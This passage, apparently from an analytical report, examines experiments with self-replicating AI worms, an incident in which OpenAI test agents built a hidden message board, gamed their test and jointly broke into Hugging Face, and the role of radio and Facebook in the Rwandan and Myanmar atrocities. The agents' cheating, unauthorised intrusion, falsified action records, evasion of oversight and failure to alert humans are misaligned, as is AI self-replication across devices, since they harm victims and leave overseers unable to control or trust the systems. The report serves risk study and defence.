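A shortage of suitable machines slows the worm more when they are hidden among unsuitable ones. If only one target in ten has both a usable flaw and enough computing power, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the effective success rate falls from 81 to 8.1 percent, and there are three or four copies after twelve hours. With one suitable target in a hundred, the worm takes almost three days to double. A real worm could screen out many poor targets quickly and so spread faster than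 these figures imply, but Palisade's agents did not have to search for suitable targets.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them able to hold their worm's model. The number of these in machines with a flaw that a worm could reach matters more than the total, but it is unknown.

### Fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a worm could work without any such processors. They looked at cheap internet-connected devices, which are plentiful and badly protected. They split the replication process into parts and tested some of them separately.

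They first tested whether the hardware could run a model at all. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about 55 dollars each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

Another test examined whether a small model could set up the software needed to run a language model on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, did this on eight of nine types of hardware. When each generation of agents left notes for the next, its success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones.

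The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud that accepted connections without a password. An agent running GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many to run on a television box. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The other open-weight models in the test could not complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. A large model can therefore direct the copying while a small model does some of the steps, but no small model copied itself from device to device in Anthropic's tests.

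Speed is a separate obstacle. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. It calculated these times from the rate at which the television boxes produced text, rather than observing them. At 0.39 tokens a second, the Gemma estimate corresponds to between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens per installation, which a data-centre GPU could produce far sooner.

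The worm's copies would work in parallel, so if every infected device infected one more every 28 hours without fail, 21 doublings would bring the total to two million in about 25 days. Failures would lengthen this, perhaps by a lot, and Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, but that figure adds up the 28 hours spent on each device and so makes the threat sound more remote than it is.

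A botnet of two million devices is realistic. Kimwolf infected more than that, mostly off-brand Android television boxes, without needing a language model on each. Some of these boxes left the factory with a maintenance connection open to anyone. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of Kimwolf's size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, one for every 15 boxes. Their combined output would match around 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, or one H100 for about every 50,000 boxes. The fleet would add little to an attacker's computing power. It would be useful mainly because it would be spread over so many homes that nobody could switch it off at one point.

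### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified test by the end of 2026, with small self-copying models possible soon after. They assume that small models will keep improving at their past rate on a general index of AI capability. They published more than two months before that deadline, when the outcome was still unknown. The forecast could come true without any worm appearing, because the test left out the break-in and better performance in it would not fix the slow hardware.

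Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reported that Anthropic had not yet seen a full rogue replicator. The closest real cases involve people using AI as a tool. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operations while humans made a handful of decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than his researchers. In September 2026, he suggested that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far more than NotPetya cost, but less than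 a tenth of the ten-trillion-dollar threshold for a global catastrophe. To reach that threshold, a botnet of two million devices would have to cause an average of 5 million dollars in damage per device. None of the laboratory experiments measured economic damage, so they support neither figure.

### What the experiments made easy

All three groups gave their agents vulnerable targets. In the Toronto network, every machine had a planted flaw and could contact any other, and no security software was running. Palisade's systems were deliberately vulnerable, and Anthropic's test left out the break-in. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a critic named O'Reilly pointed out the planted flaws in Palisade's test and added that malware had been copying itself between computers for decades. As far as he knew in May 2026, no one had done this outside a test with a language model running on the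 victims' own machines.

Guan and colleagues concede that their network was artificially dense with flaws and that they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or evade active defences. They say they wanted to measure how well the worm could reason about realistic weaknesses, and that they deliberately gave it no means of hiding. They expect better models to write less faulty code. Anthropic's researchers left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models could exploit flaws. Both explanations are reasonable defences of the experimental designs, but they don't fill the gap in the evidence, because a worm needs all the steps to work in sequence on machines that somebody may be guarding.

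The agents were also acting on a prompt from Palisade that told them to hack and replicate, so the test measured whether they could do so, not whether they would do so unasked. This offers limited reassurance, because a criminal can write the same prompt, and in July 2026 agents in a cybersecurity test broke into a real company.

Experts also disagree about whether these worms are a new kind of threat. Guan and colleagues call theirs "fundamentally new", whereas the security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that AI does not create a new risk but can act with unprecedented speed and scale. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. The flaws and self-copying software are both old, but tailoring an attack to each machine used to take a skilled person's time. If tailoring comes to cost almost nothing, small and obscure targets will no longer be protected by not being worth the trouble.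 The experiments so far count against Schneier's point about speed, since the Toronto worm needed days, whereas Slammer reached most of its targets within minutes.

### Defences against a slow worm

Patching still helps against an adaptive worm, but it has to cover many weaknesses and come before the attack. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use similar AI agents to search their own networks for flaws and mistakes. Organisations would also need to fix the flaws quickly, because a company that takes a month to test and install a patch remains exposed for that month. The Toronto worm took five days to reach half the network, which would give defenders some time to respond, though faster hardware would shorten it.

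Separating parts of a network limits the damage from attacks that patches don't stop. If a company divides 1,000 machines into ten equal groups and blocks traffic between them, a worm that enters one group can reach at most 100 machines. But some connections have to stay open, and stolen passwords may work across them. So Guan and colleagues also recommend checking a user's identity at every request, instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

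An AI worm is easier to spot than a conventional one because its model is so large. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, or 12 million times the size of Slammer. Sending gigabytes of data is unusual for a television box, and boxes sharing one model would have to exchange messages constantly. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes the resulting trade-off between stealth and speed. Watching for large transfers will not catch every infection, because a device could download the model from a public website, and the Toronto worm's copies on weak machines carried no model and sent their queries to a stronger infected machine.

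Internet providers can also cut off customers whose devices are infected. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that this approach removed 92 percent of Mirai infections in 14 days, a figure that presumably covers only the customers whom providers isolated, not the whole botnet. If infected devices dropped out at a constant daily rate matching that figure, each would stay active for about 5.5 days on average. A worm that took 28 hours to make each new copy would make nearly five in that time, a reproduction number well above one, so it would keep spreading. At 150 hours per copy, the reproduction number would be about 0.9, and the worm would slowly die out. If providers isolated devices after one day on average, even the 28-hour worm would have a reproduction number below one.

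Isolating a device does not repair it, however. If the maker of a television box never fixes a flaw, the box can catch the same worm again as soon as its owner reconnects it. Britain has banned default passwords, which removes one common weakness from new products but does not protect the devices already in people's homes, many of which will never get a patch. Schneier says the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

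## The Hugging Face attack: AI agents that recruited one another by message

The laboratory worms had to install software on each machine they took over. In July 2026, AI agents that were already running recruited one another for a break-in just by leaving messages. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

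Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The other is OpenAI's technical report. The agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, copied some private data and code, and in small tests falsified the records of their own actions. Neither report estimates the damage in dollars.

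### The message board

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to keep them running for days.

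All these agents downloaded software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents used it too. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the request while searching the store for ways to cheat, and they replied with folder names of their own. One agent's recorded reasoning began "OH MY GOD!" when it found these messages.

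By the end of 13 July the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Based on Wijk and colleagues' counts for each category, the agents used about half of these to share information or ideas and a quarter to ask for something. They used only about 5 percent to try to coordinate, such as by claiming a job or telling others to wait.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the academic paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check they expected. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments for this work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked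 at random, nine had received a job that traced back to that agent.

### How agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful, and asked whether anyone could get in. Another agent responded the next day by posting working login details, but the agents made little progress for most of that day. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. A second agent confirmed it and posted the result, and a third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

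About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part before the confirmation, and over 90 percent afterwards. Wijk and colleagues base the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so roughly 480 of the 700 attackers were already members. Newcomers needed no invitation, because any agent that listed the folders saw what the others were doing. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly, often by picking a job already under way.

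To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
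| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One acknowledged the problem, then concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent refused to get involved after it inferred that another agent was behind a set of malicious uploads. A second agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen login details. Agents also restrained one another on the board. When one asked for consent to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

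None of the agents tried to warn a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some of those decided it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it because no user was present.

### What ended it

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. The eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because there was no sign that so many were about to run out of budget together, but they could not identify it. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

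OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. According to OpenAI, its staff found suspicious activity on its systems after an alert on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. They then disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and by 25 July they had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face could replace its stolen login details and OpenAI could rebuild its damaged systems, but nobody can undo the copying of private data.

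### What the investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from transcripts OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only about 30 percent of the agents' activity in the attack. They noted the gap in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They estimate that this material covers slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

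Three people could not read that much in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They had no access to the other model, which was unreleased and used for research, so they could not test how it would behave under different conditions. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

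OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions.

The two reports differ on which form of cheating mainly motivated the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still describes the agents as trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their classifier labeled this the primary motive for about 60 percent of the 100 joiners, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30 percent. But most of the agents had both motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels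 carefully. Neither report suggests that the agents set out to hurt Hugging Face.

### Whether it was contagion

The board grew quickly at first. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, a doubling about every 31 minutes. Three hours later there were 76, so the doubling time had lengthened to almost six hours. A contagion with plenty of targets left would have kept doubling at the same rate. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Most agents never took part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 (the exact number is not public), the 1,200 on the board were 6 percent of them.

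The reproduction number fits this case badly because the spread was more like people falling ill from a contaminated well than people infecting each other. In the formula R = c × p × D, D is how long each case keeps infecting others. A message in a shared folder stays there after the agent that wrote it has stopped running, so the time that matters is how long the board lasts. Agents that arrived after 13 July found the old messages and picked up habits from them, including a way of signing posts to prove who had written them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control of it.

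The timing of the attack gives contagion some support. Joining should have been fastest when about half the agents had joined if participants drew in others, but straight after the announcement, at around 05:00 on 11 July, if the agents were all reacting to that. Suppose the share taking part rose from 20 percent at 05:00 to 90 percent by some time between noon and 16:00. A standard S-shaped curve would then pass the halfway mark between about 07:40 and 09:15, and the busiest hour for joining was between 08:00 and 09:00. This match is weak evidence, because agents that read the board at different times would also have joined late, and the attack's continuing progress gave them new reasons to join.

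### Whether the agents persuaded one another

Much of what happened can be explained without assuming that the agents persuaded one another. According to OpenAI, the impossible tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Most of the agents on the board were stuck in the same way and wanted the same thing before they read any messages.

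Most of the agents were also copies of one model, and copies tend to have the same ideas. Agents had built an earlier message board in May. OpenAI wiped it on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. Within about 19 hours of the first agents starting, agents had built another board. The agent that founded the main board five hours later did not know about that one. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Agents also understood each other's clipped messages at once, even when these seemed to contain too little context for an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest that being instances of the same or similar models may have helped.

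OpenAI traces the habit to training. It had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some agents in training improvised their own channels and earned rewards for the results. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. Every copy of it therefore started the July test already inclined to look for other agents and work with them, so the habit spread by broadcast, as part of the model itself.

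Messages still made a difference, because hundreds of agents could not each have found the login details and the way in. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident. The clearest attempts to persuade another agent came in a side project, where recruiters asked agents to run experiments that would ruin their own tasks but give the others information. One agent agreed, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another argued that it had nothing left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first apparently gave in, although the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

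The model an agent ran on may also have affected whether it joined the attack. The investigators' main set of transcripts from the board included 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that about 95 percent of the attackers ran on the research model and about 5 percent on Sol. With 700 attackers, that means about 62 percent of the research model's agents on the board joined, compared with about 29 percent of Sol's. This comparison is only suggestive, because the shares are rounded and the two groups may have differed in budget or starting time.

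The most likely explanation is that the messages gave the agents a target and the tools, and that so many agents responded in the same way because they shared a goal and ran on the same model. Showing the same board to agents with solvable tasks, or to another company's models, would help separate these causes, but neither report includes such an experiment.

### Instructions that copy themselves

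A stricter form of contagion between AI systems is possible. Language models receive instructions and ordinary text through the same channel and can confuse the two, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email that the recipient's AI assistant may follow. If the instruction also tells the assistant to copy the same text into the emails it sends, the assistants that read those emails may do the same. The attack can spread this way without running a program on anyone's machine.

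Since 2024, security researchers have shown in laboratory tests that assistants built on widely used models can pass on such instructions. Later experiments found the same weakness in groups of cooperating agents, and that filters and labels marking text from other agents can reduce the spread.

The contagion formula fits this case well. Suppose an infected assistant sends 20 emails a day, one recipient in ten has a vulnerable kind of assistant, and half of those assistants follow the instructions in the email. The infected assistant then infects one other each day, so if its owner takes three days to notice, R is three. A filter that catches nine out of ten such emails lowers R to 0.3, and the outbreak dies out.

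Every agent could read the messages on OpenAI's board, and the agents passed on what they found useful, so the messages did not need to include instructions to copy them. A filter for self-replicating text would probably have missed them.

### Many users, few models

If millions of people use agents built on the same few models, a message that persuades one agent will probably persuade many others in the same position. The agents form a monoculture, sharing judgement as well as code. An employer can expect a few in a thousand staff to object to a bad plan and perhaps tell somebody, but none of the 1,200 agents on the board is known to have told anybody.

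Ordinary users' agents have less in common than the agents in the test did, because one may be booking flights while another sorts invoices. To recruit one another, they would need a shared obstacle and a place to leave messages, and both could arise by accident. For example, an airline's website might fail and leave thousands of customers' agents unable to get refunds. If one agent found a loophole and described it on a public page, the others might find the page when they searched for help.

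OpenAI's agents also ran without the safeguards that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Many agents could still attack if enough were running. If there were a million agents and half would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave 5,000, about seven times as many as attacked Hugging Face.

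Using a wider variety of models would help only to the extent that they behave differently, and Wijk and colleagues note reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. Separating agents from one another is more direct, but it works only if nothing they share can hold a message. Giving them an obvious way to alert a person would take little effort, though most of the agents in July never looked for one.

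OpenAI now has software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though staff would still have had to act on the alert. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's account, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

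## Rwanda and Myanmar: radio and Facebook in mass violence

In Rwanda in 1994 and in Myanmar in 2017, people used radio and Facebook, respectively, to call an ethnic minority vermin while soldiers, militias and civilians were killing its members. There is a disputed estimate of how much violence radio caused in Rwanda, but no comparable estimate for Facebook in Myanmar, only several official and private judgments of its role.

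### RTLM and the genocide

About 10 percent of Rwandans in the early 1990s were Tutsi, and most of the rest were Hutu. In 1990 a Tutsi-led rebel army invaded from Uganda. In April 1994 somebody shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days, Hutu extremists seized the government and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi. By the time the rebels defeated them in July, the army, militias and ordinary civilians had killed between 500,000 and a million people.

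Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), founded by Hutu hardliners, went on the air in July 1993, and its music, gossip and phone-in shows soon made it the country's most popular station. After the coup it became the voice of the new government. Its broadcasters called Tutsi "cockroaches", described killing them as self-defence, and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. They also threatened Hutu who refused to take part, and listeners had reason to believe these threats because the army and militias were killing moderate Hutu by the thousand. A listener might therefore join out of fear, or to loot a neighbour's house, without having changed his mind about the Tutsi.

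### How hills made reception close to random

Comparing villages that could hear RTLM with villages that could not is misleading if the station's owners put their transmitters where people were already inclined to violence. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) avoids this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. FM radio works best when nothing stands between the transmitter and the receiver, so a ridge can block the signal to one village but not to another in the same district that is equally far from the transmitter and equally high up.

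He took the positions and strengths of RTLM's two transmitters, one on Mount Muhe in the northwest and one in the capital, Kigali, and used software to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country. This gave him the share of each village that could receive RTLM. He then estimated, in simplified form,

log(prosecutions) = β × share with reception + controls + commune effect + error

The controls include each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter. The commune effect means that he compares villages only within the same commune, a district of about a dozen villages. After these adjustments, reception was unrelated to the other village characteristics he could check, such as population density and distance to a main road.

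Nobody counted the killers in each village at the time, so he used prosecutions. After the genocide, Rwanda set up local courts called gacaca, which prosecuted about 77,000 people as organisers or members of militias and other armed groups, and about 433,000 for violence they committed as individuals. His estimate of β for all violence is about 0.5. The outcome is a logarithm, so this implies that a village with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than one with none.

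Prosecutions might be a biased measure. If RTLM's listeners killed more Tutsi, fewer witnesses survived to accuse them, and the estimate would be too low. It would be too high if radio reception made prosecution easier after the war. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis for the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was less extreme than RTLM in 1994 and later belonged to the Tutsi-led government. Its reception had no significant effect on prosecutions. He also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 that asked mothers how many of their children had died. They reported more deaths where RTLM's reception was better, mainly among sons, which fits the killers' tendency to target males.

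The test with Radio Rwanda is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Studying “Radio Machete”*, Richards, Baele and Coan (2019) criticize researchers for largely ignoring that station, which also contributed to the virulent rhetoric. If its broadcasts were nearly as virulent as RTLM's, their lack of effect would need explaining.

### A tenth of the participants

Only about 20 percent of Rwanda's population, or about 1.45 million of roughly 7.3 million people, could receive RTLM, according to Yanagizawa-Drott's data. In the median village, the signal covered only a tenth of the area.

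To estimate the station's total effect, he calculated how many prosecutions there would have been with no RTLM.

| Kind of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By militias and other armed groups | 77,000 | about 22,000 | 29.0% |
| By individuals | 433,000 | about 28,000 | 6.5% |
| All | 510,000 | about 51,000 | 9.9% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

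About 6,000 of the 22,000 militia cases came from radio reception in the militia member's own village, and the other 16,000 came from reception in villages up to 10 kilometres away. Per person exposed, reception in a neighbouring village had only a fifth of the effect of reception in the member's own village, but about twenty times as many people lived in the surrounding villages. Individual violence showed no such effect from reception in neighbouring villages.

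For every militia member who joined because they could receive RTLM where they lived, nearly three more joined because people nearby could listen. Reception more than 10 kilometres away made no measurable difference. Killers interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld said that militia reinforcements arrived by car from the surrounding area and pressured local men to keep up with them. It is impossible to tell from the data whether these visitors spread RTLM's message or simply made joining safer and harder to refuse.

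The estimate for neighbouring villages is also imprecise. The lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is about a quarter of the central figure, so the militia total could be much smaller than 22,000.

Excluding the militia spillover, RTLM accounts for about 34,000 participants, or one for every 43 people within range, including children and Tutsi. Even a station that called for murder with the government's approval seems to have led only a small fraction of its potential audience to take part.

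### What the perpetrators said

The political scientist Scott Straus reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, which reports his 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators. They were men and women who had confessed and been sentenced, picked at random in 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part in the attacks, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after being asked or ordered to in person, usually by an official, a local notable or a group of violent men going from house to house.

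These answers conflict less with the estimate of a tenth than they seem to. The 15 percent who said yes are a larger share than the estimated 9.9 percent. If radio incited a few militia leaders who then recruited everyone else, the recruits would truthfully say that a person had recruited them. Yanagizawa-Drott himself uses Straus's interviews to explain the effect on neighbouring villages. In Straus's sample, those who said radio had incited them also committed more violence and were more often leaders, though Straus notes that the most violent people may simply have been the ones who liked the station.

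Straus's second argument is that most of the killing was over by early May, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts cited by the international tribunal for Rwanda date from 13 May or later. The judges listed only about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place that killers then attacked. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny part of a genocide with at least half a million victims.

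The timing argument depends on recordings of early broadcasts, and very few exist. Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, only four of which are known to come from the first month of the genocide. That is too few to be confident that the early broadcasts were mild. Richards and colleagues also object that he used only translations and did not sufficiently justify his selection. Even mild broadcasts may have encouraged violence, if what mattered was listeners learning that the government was on the killers' side.

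His third argument is that violence broke out in many places RTLM could not reach. This is good evidence that the station was not needed to start a massacre, but RTLM could still have made massacres larger. The argument also depends on the station's range, for which the two researchers use conflicting sources. Straus relies on a technician who testified that the Kigali transmitter had 100 watts and the one on Mount Muhe was weaker. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures, mostly from a Rwandan government agency, put the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, the reception map behind the estimate of a tenth is wrong.

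A later version of Straus's study, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still describes radio's effects as conditional and marginal. Part of the dispute is about wording, because one participant in ten could be called marginal even though that amounts to 51,000 people.

### Whether reception measures listening

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018), who worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group, disputes the estimate itself. His main objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott measured who could receive RTLM at home, not who listened to it. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios to the fields and that people gathered around a neighbour's set. In Rwanda, one militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then told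 everyone what he had heard. Farmers working on a slope may have had good reception even if their village as a whole did not.

This criticism is fair, but the error is more likely to have led to an underestimate of the effect than an overestimate. If people in "unexposed" villages were hearing RTLM anyway, the comparison understates the difference the station made. The error would create a false effect only if it was related to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that the shape of the local hills may have influenced both where people settled and how well the software predicted their reception, but he doesn't show that it did.

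He also notes that 34 percent of households owned a radio while only 20 percent of people had RTLM reception, and takes this as a sign that the reception data miss many listeners. The comparison is weak because the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed, and people who could not get RTLM could still listen to Radio Rwanda and foreign stations.

Danning tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, applied it to the remaining quarter, and repeated this many times with different divisions. Given two villages not used to fit it, the model correctly predicted which had more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time with the radio variable and 64.5 percent without it.

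A real but modest effect could easily fail this test. In Yanagizawa-Drott's results, a typical difference in reception (one standard deviation) changes prosecutions by 12 or 13 percent. If one village had 200 prosecutions and another had 400 for reasons unrelated to radio, raising the first by 12 percent would give 224 and leave the ranking unchanged. The test does show that a map of RTLM's signal would have been almost no help in forecasting where Rwandans would kill.

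Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing, although an earlier study of hers had linked coverage to violence starting sooner. Comparing whole communes loses the differences between neighbouring villages that make Yanagizawa-Drott's method convincing, and the results may again be skewed by where the owners chose to put their transmitters. Her result is still a reason for caution, because an effect that raised participation by a tenth nationwide might be expected to appear in a comparison of communes too.

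RTLM probably increased participation. The estimate of a tenth is the best available, but it relies on one set of reception data and one method, and the part about militias is especially uncertain.

### How Facebook became Myanmar's internet

Under military rule, a SIM card in Myanmar could cost more than $1,000. Two foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014 and sold SIM cards for about $1.50. Millions of people got their first phone and their first internet connection together, and shops often installed Facebook for them. In 2016 Facebook introduced Free Basics, which let people use a version of Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had about 18 million users in Myanmar, a third of the population, and many of them used it for news, messages and search.

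The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Most have no citizenship, and many people in Myanmar regard them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked about 30 police posts. The army responded by burning villages and killing and raping Rohingya. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh within a year. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in refugee camps that at least 6,700 had died violently in the first month, and UN investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

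Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. Reuters reported in August 2018 that more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims were still online. Some called them dogs or maggots, and others urged readers to shoot them. Nationalist monks had large followings. A week into the campaign, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his Facebook page that Myanmar had no Rohingya race. According to *The New York Times*, as many as 700 military personnel worked on a covert operation that built up pages about pop stars and other harmless subjects, then used them to spread propaganda. In September 2017, messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an imminent attack by Muslims, and warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists.

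Facebook depended largely on users to report such posts and on staff who could read them. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. By 2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people doing this work, or one for every 300,000 users.

### Three verdicts on Facebook

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook was a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hatred, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission's chairman had told reporters in March that social media played a "determining role", but the written report was more careful. It called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence, and regretted that the company could not supply data on hate speech in Myanmar.

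In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants found that people had used the platform to spread hatred and cause harm, and that posts had been linked to offline violence. They also stressed the role of Myanmar's politics and laws, and concluded that Facebook alone could not bring about the changes the country needed. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent the misuse.

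Amnesty International went furthest, concluding in 2022 that Meta (formerly Facebook) had "substantially contributed" to the abuses the Rohingya suffered. It argued, based partly on internal documents leaked by a former employee, that Facebook's ranking algorithms had promoted hateful posts because such posts kept users engaged. Amnesty said Meta owed the Rohingya compensation. The company had already turned down refugees' request for $1 million for education in the camps.

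All three agree that Facebook carried a great deal of incitement and that the company neglected the problem. They disagree about Facebook's responsibility, which depends on what the company knew and could have done as well as on what posts on the platform caused. None of them estimated how many attackers would have stayed at home without Facebook, or how many soldiers would have behaved differently.

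The Rwandan evidence is therefore much stronger on cause and effect, despite the objections to it, while the Burmese evidence is better on content because more posts survive than recordings of RTLM. One study does compare places within Myanmar. Bergren and Bailard (2017), cited by Danning, linked greater availability of mobile phones to less violent conflict there. This is weak evidence about the attack on the Rohingya, because having a phone signal is not the same as being exposed to hatred on Facebook, and the data must predate the worst of the violence.

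A study like Yanagizawa-Drott's would also be harder to do in Myanmar. In Rwanda, hundreds of thousands of civilians took part, and each could decide whether to join. In Rakhine State, soldiers following orders did most of the killing. Facebook's main effect may have been to make the campaign popular in the rest of the country, which a comparison of neighbouring villages would miss.

### Why the medium was not enough

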